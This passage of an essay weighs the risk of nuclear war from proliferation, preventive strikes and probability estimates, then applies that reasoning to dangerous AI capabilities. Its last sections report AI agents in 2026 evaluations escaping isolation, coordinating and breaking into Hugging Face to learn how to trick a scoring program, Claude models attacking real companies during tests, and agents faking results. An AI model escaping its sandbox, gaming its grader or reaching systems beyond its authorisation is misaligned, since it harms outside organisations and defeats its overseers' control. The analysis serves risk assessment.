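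Kennedy was warning about what could happen if policy did not change, so the fact that it did not happen does not show that he misread the danger. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that such fears helped keep weapons from spreading. China's test in 1964 alarmed Washington into supporting a treaty against proliferation and putting more pressure on its allies. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon weapons programmes in the following decades.

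South Africa shows that a state can stop wanting the bomb. It kept its six bombs disassembled. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government planned to reveal the bombs, and if necessary drop one into the ocean, to frighten the United States into helping. President F. W. de Klerk later said the government disarmed because this danger had passed, with a ceasefire in Angola, independence for Namibia and the end of the Cold War. Some historians suspect that the white government also did not want to leave the weapons to its successors. South Africa disarmed while five much larger arsenals still existed, which we would not expect from the Canberra proposition.

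Although existing arsenals tempt some states to build a bomb, they give others a reason not to. Many states that could build one rely on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that states with such a guarantee were less likely to seek nuclear weapons of their own. If the United States disarmed, Japan and South Korea might reconsider their decision not to build them. Sagan pointed out that these guarantees create a dilemma for American policy, because promising to use nuclear weapons for an ally reassures the ally but also signals to everyone else that the weapons are useful and legitimate.

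The NPT is a bargain meant to manage the problem. Since 1970 it has allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbidden its other members to acquire them, while the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Under the security model, that promise hardly matters, and states stay in the treaty because it assures them that their neighbours are not building a bomb. Under the norms model, the five weaken the treaty whenever they ignore their promise.

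The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. US insistence on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme apparently blocked agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament. By the last day, negotiators had already cut from the draft any expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for Russia and the United States to replace New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the third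 failure "disastrous for this regime" in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

He may be right, but the earlier failures, in 2015 and 2022, led to no new nuclear-armed state. The treaty remains in force whether or not its members can agree on a text. If a member gave the three months' notice required to leave, that would be much stronger evidence that the bargain is failing. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving, in 2003.

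### Attacks on bombs that did not exist

A government may go to war to stop another from getting nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished French-built reactor near Baghdad. The raid delayed any use of the reactor for weapons, but Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid, and that the raid turned this into a determined effort. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

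Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 had a better result. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, and seven years later the Islamic State captured the area where it had stood.

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that it still had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. UN inspectors, led by Hans Blix, had found no stockpiles and wanted more time. After the invasion, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical stocks around the same time. Saddam Hussein had maintained some ambiguity about whether Iraq still had such weapons, partly to deter Iran. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years after the invasion.

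Iran had nuclear material but, as far as anyone has shown, no bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Western governments believe that it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that her agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon. By June it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual in a bomb. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in Castanet's *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* that this could make as many as ten weapons if Iran chose to build them.

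Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and President Trump said the aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The heaviest fighting ended in April, but American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire in November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

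The strikes heavily damaged the sites, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding them, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But the strikes also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 it could not verify where the 440 kilograms were or rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening the country.

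None of the targets in these wars had a nuclear weapon, so the wars are not direct evidence that possessing one provokes attack. Critics of the arsenals can reply that Israel's bomb helped make Saddam want one. The link to Israel's bomb is less direct for Iran, whose weapons work seems to have grown out of its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iraq attacked it with chemical weapons.

The wars are better evidence against proliferation. A state is most exposed to attack between starting to seek a bomb and being able to retaliate with one. Nobody has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since its first test, while Libya gave up its programme in 2003 and NATO aircraft helped overthrow its ruler eight years later. North Korean officials have cited Iraq and Libya as reasons to keep their weapons. Each preventive attack therefore gives other states a reason not to start a programme, but it also gives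 any state that has started one a reason to hide it and finish quickly.

How strongly the attacks on Iran and Iraq count against preventive war depends on what would have happened without them. Nobody knows whether Iran would have built a bomb if Israel and the United States had not attacked it. Iraq in 2003 is the clearest case against preventive war, because the attackers were wrong to think Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and inspectors were already in the country.

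Abolition would not remove this danger and might increase it. If Schelling was right that the first few weapons in a disarmed world could be decisive, governments there would have a stronger motive to attack on suspicion. Supporters of abolition would reply that inspectors in such a world could go anywhere, but inspectors' wide access in Iraq in early 2003 did not prevent the invasion.

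## How large the risk is and what it must be weighed against

The disputes over accidents, false alarms and proliferation are partly about how large the risk is. Most people would keep a weapon that might prevent a world war if the chance of nuclear war were one in a million a year, but not if it were 10 per cent a year. Nobody can measure the chance directly, because the only nuclear attacks so far came in August 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Researchers have to infer it from the years without nuclear war, from crises that ended safely, or from the judgement of specialists and forecasters.

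### What survival proves

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the probability of such use had been p every year, the chance of 81 years without it would be (1 − p)⁸¹, which falls below 5 per cent once p is above about 3.6 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the record therefore rules out a constant risk above about 3.6 per cent a year, but not a lower one. Counting from 1955, when Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* says the era of nuclear deterrence began, would raise the limit to about 4.1 per cent.

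Below that limit, the record is only weak evidence for one estimate over another. The chance of getting through 81 years is 44 per cent at a risk of 1 per cent a year and 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so survival favours the lower figure by only about two to one. The record is also very weak evidence about the risk in any single year, because the world would have got through 1962 half the time even if the chance of war that year had been one in two.

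Years without a nuclear attack do count against some very high forecasts. In 2007, Richard Garwin estimated a 20 per cent chance each year that terrorists would set off a nuclear weapon in an American or European city (listed in Scouras, 2019, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*). If he had been right, the chance of 19 years without such an attack would have been only about 1.4 per cent.

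Survivors' records can mislead, because nobody is left to study the history of a world in which everyone died. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, work out how large this observation selection effect could be. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity would survive it. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

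PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, the share is about 9 per cent. Survivors who took their own past as typical would underestimate the catastrophe's probability by a factor of 5.5.

The bias almost disappears when Q is close to 1. If humanity had a 99 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear war, survivors would estimate the probability of the 50 per cent event at 49.7 per cent. Scouras thinks no credible nuclear war would kill everyone, so a war in 1962 would nearly always have left people who knew about it. The bias is larger if we count how many people would be alive to ask the question. A war that halved the later population would then have the same effect as a Q of 50 per cent, and survivors would underestimate the probability of the 50 per cent event by a factor of 1.5. That error is still small compared with the other uncertainties.

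Ćirković and colleagues focused mainly on natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that we could never find an extinction in our own past but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. Their disagreement matters little for nuclear war.

### Estimates built from near-misses

A perfect safety record can hide a danger that smaller failures reveal. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. Then a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Before that, Concorde's tyres had already failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower aircraft, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank. An analyst could have combined these rates with data on fires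 in other aircraft and seen the danger before anyone died.

Hellman applied this method to nuclear deterrence in 2008, looking only at crises over Cuba. He explained the steps to Stanford students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis: the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6 per cent a year. Only the first event led to a crisis, so he multiplied the rate by a third to get a 2 per cent chance of a crisis each year. He then estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.

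The estimated chance of full-scale nuclear war was 0.02 to 0.5 per cent each year. This implies a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the first use of a nuclear weapon would grow into a full-scale war.

Hellman called his range a lower bound because it left out every crisis that did not involve Cuba. But it is a lower bound only if the probabilities he included are not too high, and one of them depends on whose judgment of the 1962 crisis is believed. Kennedy thought the chance of war had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy put it at one in 100, and the Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because the Americans had not known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to repel an invasion. Replacing Hellman's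 10 per cent with Bundy's figure would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002 per cent.

Hellman now prefers a simpler argument that puts the risk at 1 per cent a year, by which he means anything from about 0.3 to 3 per cent. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he considered 10 per cent too high because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years, and 0.1 per cent too low because present policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war.

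He argues against the lower figure on the grounds that the world has had one crisis as bad as Cuba in 66 years. At that rate, a thousand years would bring about fifteen, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. This again depends on whose estimate of the odds of war in such a crisis is used. With one crisis every 66 years, the risk is 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year at Kennedy's odds, but only 0.015 per cent at Bundy's. The frequency of crises is also uncertain, since a single case in 66 years is statistically consistent with anything from one every 12 years to one every 2,600.

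The war in Ukraine made Hellman more worried. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the risk before the war to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during it to playing every year. With six chambers, that is about 1 per cent a year before the war and 17 per cent during it. At 17 per cent a year, there would still have been a 58 per cent chance of getting through the war's first three years, so the fact that nobody used a nuclear weapon in that time does not refute him.

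Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, covered many more routes to war than Hellman but declined to estimate the total probability. Their model has 14 linked scenarios in two main branches, depending on whether the state that strikes first intends to do so or wrongly believes it is retaliating. The scenarios also differ in whether fighting had already begun, whether anyone meant to escalate, and whether a false alarm or a stray explosion, such as a terrorist bomb, played a part.

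Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, the only one that became a nuclear war. Getting a probability from this list requires judging how close each of the others came to nuclear war. Bruno Tertrais thinks none came close, while Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many did. Baum and colleagues concluded that any overall probability would involve considerable guesswork and probably be quite wrong. That seems fair, but governments can't avoid guessing. A government that keeps its missiles on high alert is acting as if the attack it hopes to deter were a greater danger than a mistaken launch.

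### What experts and forecasters expect

Experts disagree widely about how likely a nuclear attack is. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the chance of one somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent, and only 18 of them chose the most common range, 1 to 9 per cent. Scouras points out that most of them must have been wrong, whatever the true figure was. He also notes that individual estimates tend to be either 1 or 50 per cent, which suggests that human intuition on this question is fairly crude.

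He is equally doubtful about the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show how near it thinks the world is to catastrophe. The clock has no defined scale, so nobody can say whether five minutes to midnight is twice as dangerous as ten. Its editors reset it too rarely to capture short crises, and the Cuban missile crisis happened while the clock showed the danger declining.

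In the largest survey of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among 110 experts, 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests) and 10 per cent among 401 members of the American public. The survey was a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network.

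These medians equal about 0.24, 0.05 and 0.5 per cent a year when spread over the 21 years from 2024. The table compares them with the other estimates. The figures for 2022 come from an earlier forecasting tournament with 12 experts and 88 superforecasters.

| Basis | What it counts | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival since 1945 | Any nuclear war | Below 3.6% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
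| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war | 0.3% to 3% |
| Experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the population by a tenth | About 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | About 0.06% |
| Experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% (middle half of answers: 0.05% to 1%) |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 0.05% (middle half: 0.007% to 0.11%) |

The estimates differ partly because they count different events. The false alarm model described earlier gave a median of 0.9 per cent a year for one route between two countries, almost four times the experts' figure for all routes combined. But that model counts any launch, even one that kills far fewer than 10 million people.

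The experts' and superforecasters' estimates for the same event differ by a factor of five, and it isn't clear which group to trust. The superforecasters spent longer on the survey, a median of about 13 hours compared with 7.5 for the experts. But most of the evidence for such forecasters' accuracy comes from questions about the next one to six months. The experts know more about the weapons, though people who already fear nuclear war may be more likely to study it for a living. Those who gave low estimates cited the absence of nuclear war since 1945, the fear of retaliation and better safety mechanisms. Some added that killing 10 million people would require attacks on major cities, which they thought unlikely even in a nuclear war.

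The forecasts date from spring 2024, before India struck Pakistani air bases, the United States and Israel bombed Iran, and New START expired. The median expert then saw a 25 per cent chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon by 2030, and thought an Iranian weapon would raise the risk of catastrophe by half. The attacks on Iran may have raised or lowered that chance.

Hellman sent his 2020 comments to a National Academies committee that Congress had asked to examine methods for analysing nuclear risk. The committee's 2023 report discussed the limits of these methods and gave no overall probability of nuclear war.

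### How much of the risk is unintended

Williams and colleagues asked participants how likely deliberate, inadvertent and accidental nuclear detonations were before 2030, excluding tests. They counted a detonation as inadvertent only if the state that fired wrongly believed it was under attack. For each kind, participants also estimated how knowing it would happen would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. They were not asked what share of the risk was unintended.

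| Detonation before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk of catastrophe | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 4 times as high | 0.5% | 6.7 times as high |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 3 times as high | 0.1% | 3 times as high |
| Accidental | 1.0% | Unchanged | 0.05% | Unchanged |

We can roughly estimate the unintended share by multiplying each chance by its associated risk and comparing the first two rows. Inadvertent attacks then account for about half of the danger on the experts' figures, but only about a twelfth on the superforecasters'. These shares are very approximate, because medians from different questions don't strictly combine in this way and a catastrophe that follows a detonation need not result from it.

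The survey's definitions also make the unintended share look smaller. If a leader knowingly fires because she is losing a war that neither side wanted, the survey classifies the attack as deliberate, whereas earlier sections called this an inadvertent war. Participants thought that fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe, so much of the danger they had in mind probably starts with a conflict that escalates.

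The participants were much less worried about accidental explosions. The median participant would not change their forecast after one, and about 15 per cent would lower theirs because the shock might push governments to act. If they are right, such explosions contribute little to the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

The experts also thought governments could remove much of the risk while keeping their weapons. The median expert expected six policies together to halve the chance of catastrophe, and the median superforecaster expected them to cut it by 42 per cent. The two most popular policies were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and a review by each state of its safeguards against mistaken use. These forecasts support the view that much of the danger comes from how states deploy and control their weapons. However, the median expert saw only a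 15 per cent chance that governments would adopt either of these two policies, and expected half of the risk to remain even if they adopted all six.

### The wars on the other side of the scale

Hellman compares nuclear deterrence with nuclear power. A modern power station has less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of catastrophic failure each year, so his 2008 range is equivalent to the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 such stations. The comparison shows how much more risk people accept from the weapons, but it leaves out any wars the weapons prevent.

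To include those wars, we can compare average deaths per year. Possession lowers expected deaths only if

(fall in the yearly chance of a conventional great-power war) × (its deaths) > (yearly chance of nuclear war) × (its deaths).

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight a general war once every fifty years, and that the weapons prevent all such wars. The yearly chance of a general war then falls by 2 percentage points. If each war would have killed 60 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War, the weapons prevent an average of 1.2 million deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, as in one of the simulated famines, a yearly probability of 0.06 per cent would cause the same average number of deaths. At any higher probability, the weapons would cause more deaths than they prevent.

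The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one input and holds the others fixed.

| Illustrative change | Break-even chance of nuclear war per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| The weapons prevent only a quarter of the conventional wars | 0.015% |
| A conventional war kills 10 million | 0.01% |
| A conventional war kills 250 million, about the same share of humanity as the Second World War | 0.25% |
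| A nuclear war kills 100 million | 1.2% |
| A nuclear war kills 5 billion | 0.024% |

With the original inputs, the experts' 0.24 per cent is four times the break-even point, while the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent is just below it. But both groups estimated the chance of a war killing more than 10 million people, and many such wars would kill far fewer than 2 billion. At the experts' figure, the weapons take more lives than they save if the average war of this kind kills more than 500 million people; at the superforecasters' figure, the average would have to exceed 2.4 billion.

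If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis happens every 66 years, and nuclear war can't start in any other way, the original break-even point is equivalent to about a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war in each crisis. Bundy's estimate for Cuba is below that and Kennedy's is far above it.

The fall in conventional war is the weakest input. If the weapons do not prevent great-power wars, they do more harm than good at any nuclear risk above zero, and the statistical evidence has not settled whether they prevent such wars. The Pentagon's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* printed a graph in which the share of the world's population killed in war drops after 1945. Scouras describes a later analysis that could not reproduce the graph from its stated source and found it misleading, mainly because its bars covered unequal periods. In a corrected version with yearly figures, deaths since the Second World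 War were comparable to those in many earlier periods, and quiet periods had typically followed earlier major wars too.

The calculation also assumes that abolition would eliminate the risk of nuclear war. If half the risk remained because states could rearm, the break-even point would double to 0.12 per cent.

Governments could also keep the weapons but make any nuclear war less destructive. Scouras warns that smaller arsenals might make nuclear war more likely because leaders would fear it less. Judged by expected deaths alone, reducing the death toll from 2 billion to 100 million would be worthwhile unless it made nuclear war more than twenty times as likely or weakened deterrence of conventional war.

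Secret biological weapons do worse in this comparison because they cannot deter enemies who don't know about them. Their existence therefore prevents no wars, and any chance of a deadly escape is a net loss.

### Losses that a count of deaths leaves out

Expected deaths may understate the danger of nuclear war. By that measure, a 1 per cent chance of killing 2 billion people is as bad as the certain death of 20 million. But the world would still have nearly all of its farms, hospitals and governments after losing 20 million people, while after losing 2 billion it might not be able to repair what remained. Scouras thinks a nuclear war could set civilisation back by centuries. He adds that American research on nuclear effects concentrated on destroying military targets and never on the power, water and transport systems that keep societies going.

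A count of deaths also doesn't show who bears the risk. Many of the people who go without food in the simulated famines live in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that has promised to use them in their defense, so they get less of any protection the weapons provide.

The largest possible loss is the lives of all future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this loss would make a war that killed everyone far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people. Scouras denies that nuclear war could cause extinction, which weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because survivors might never rebuild. If one nuclear war in a hundred ended civilisation for good, and so prevented a trillion future lives, the average loss per war would rise from 2 billion lives to 12 billion, and the break-even point would fall from 0.06 to 0.01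 per cent a year.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, thinks such calculations often exaggerate. One mistake he identifies is ignoring background risk, the chance that something else will end civilisation anyway. If other dangers carried a 1 per cent risk of ending civilisation each year, it would last about another century on average, and about 13 billion people would be born in that time at today's rate. Counting those lives would lower the break-even point only from 0.06 to about 0.056 per cent.

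## The case that the reasoning carries over to dangerous AI capabilities

A company that trains an AI model may find that the model can do something nobody there wants it to do, such as break into well-defended computers or help make a pathogen. Writers on AI safety call such an ability a dangerous capability if it could cause mass harm through misuse or a loss of control. Some of them argue, much as the Canberra commissioners did about warheads, that the danger begins as soon as the capability exists, before the company releases the model and even if everyone who works on it means well.

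For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They listed the deliberate use of AI as a weapon separately from the risk of AI systems having dangerous capabilities at all, since these capabilities could do harm through malice, a model that pursued the wrong goals, or an unintended failure. The experts rated dangerous capabilities and competition between developers as the most severe risks. On average, they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions.

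That figure is far higher than the forecasts of nuclear war, but the survey also counted much smaller catastrophes. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, whereas the nuclear forecasters considered only wars that would kill more than 10 million people. The 21.5 per cent also includes misuse, so it does not isolate unintended harm. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as a summary of what experts believe.

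### What plays the part of the stockpile

A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The weights do nothing until someone loads them onto specialised chips, usually in a data centre. A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. The equivalent of a weapons stockpile is therefore the weights together with the computers that run them.

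*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium. Chips are physical and hard to make, so governments can count and track them. A model's weights are closer to the warhead drawings that A. Q. Khan's network sold to Libya. But Libya lacked the material for a bomb, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could rent the chips to run it.

As with nuclear weapons, the risk from a dangerous AI model depends partly on how ready it is for use. Weights in an encrypted store resemble a warhead in a bunker, while a running model with tools to act on a computer and some path to the internet is closer to a missile on alert.

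AI developers are in one respect in a worse position than the owners of warheads, because they can build a dangerous capability without knowing it. They discover much of what a model can do only by testing it after training, so a company may have a dangerous capability for some time before finding out. Developers also often test models without the filters that would protect the public, since the filters would hide a model's full ability, and such a test can itself release the dangerous capability.

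### Two companies' accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It asked each AI agent, a model that can issue commands and act on a computer, to break into a test program and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, on computers cut off from the internet. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

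The agents got past the isolation, began leaving messages for one another on a message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a summary of an outside investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but had inferred from a published paper that the program would also check how they got them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores.

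The harm was small, far less than at Sverdlovsk. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company later reconstructed the incident and found that the only customer content involved was five datasets apparently connected with tests of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

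Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, but the company had told its agents to attack something. The accident therefore resembles a live-fire exercise that strays off the range more than a fire in a weapons bunker. It shows that a capability can cause harm its owner didn't intend while the owner is using it, but not that model weights in storage are dangerous.

Several minor faults had to combine, as normal accident theory predicts. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. Some of the tasks it set may also have had no solution. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed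 on the message board came from those 198.

People who blame posture can cite the same facts. OpenAI found afterwards that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that running the model with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These precautions already existed, and OpenAI had not applied them. A hundredfold cut would still leave some risk, though, and running a hundred times as many agents would return the total risk to its original level.

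Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had only six days at the company. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risk, and took no payment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, and the agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went. The hundredfold figure therefore has no outside check.

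OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in six of them its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had intended a game in which the model attacks a made-up company to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests.

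| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Continued | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program in a public software library | Reasoned that the internet must be simulated, and continued | The program ran on 15 real computers and opened the way into a security company |
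| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped | One application compromised |

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' goals, because the models were doing their assigned task and were mostly mistaken about where they were. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the evidence it published is consistent with that judgement. Inadvertent war after a false alarm would be a similar failure, because the people who launched the weapons would be doing their job while wrongly believing they were under attack.

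Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At the one-in-a-million limit American engineers set for a warhead detonating in an accident, we would expect one such event across about seven reviews of this size. The comparison doesn't account for severity, and a stolen database does far less harm than a nuclear explosion, but it shows how far AI testing is from the standards governments demand of the most dangerous machines.

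The accidents had also gone unnoticed. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything. A count of known accidents is therefore probably too low.

### How often it happens and how bad it could get

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had entered outside systems without authorisation (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Later in September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

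On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state claims the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). By then OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents. The company answered that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has tested the state's claims, and IBTimes UK points out that losing control 80 times does not mean 80 successful attacks.

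These totals can't be compared, because an "incident" may be anything from a faked test result to a break-in. But they show that what happened in July was not a freak event at one company. They also give investigators many small failures from which to estimate how often a big one might happen, which students of nuclear accidents rarely had. Hellman wanted to use Concorde's burst tyres in this way.

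None of the known incidents came close to a global catastrophe. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in a September essay that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, behaving as badly as OpenAI's, might take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). If he is right, the danger period starts in March 2027. He knows the systems well, but no published model supports his forecast. The survey by Saeri and colleagues would count damage on that scale as a catastrophe. Killing a large share of humanity would require such an attack to also disable power, water or food supplies in many countries for a long time, or an AI system to contribute to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

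### Theft, leaks and imitation

The US National Security Agency lost control of EternalBlue, a digital weapon that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency had kept the flaw secret for several years and used the tool for spying. When it learned that someone had obtained EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, a program called WannaCry used it to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and caused $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate.

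EternalBlue, a hacking tool built by the NSA, is a close precedent for the spread of a dangerous AI capability. The NSA intended to use it only against chosen targets, but the tool existed in a form that others could copy, and they used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The damage was limited because EternalBlue relied on a single software flaw and did not work on computers whose owners had installed the patch. A stolen AI model that finds flaws would be harder to neutralise, since patching one flaw would not stop it from finding others.

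In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that might stop the best-funded operations of the most capable states. They thought no company could reach the top level at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Their scale has since become a common standard. Google DeepMind built it into its safety rules in 2025, and a group of specialists called the SL5 Task Force began working out what the fifth level would take.

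There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is less reassuring than it would be for a warhead, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the theft is easier to miss. Less guarded weights have leaked. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

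Accidents and theft can also combine. By 19 July the agents in OpenAI's tests had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An agent or outsider with such access might be able to reach a model's weights. After the incident, OpenAI tightened controls on access to weights and quarantined those of the model mainly responsible. Anthropic reported that none of its models had tried to copy itself out.

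Even perfect security would only delay the spread, because other developers can build a similar model and publish its weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the gap stays the same, then sometime between January and April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with the cyber skills of a closed model released in September 2026. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, even with Fuchs's help.

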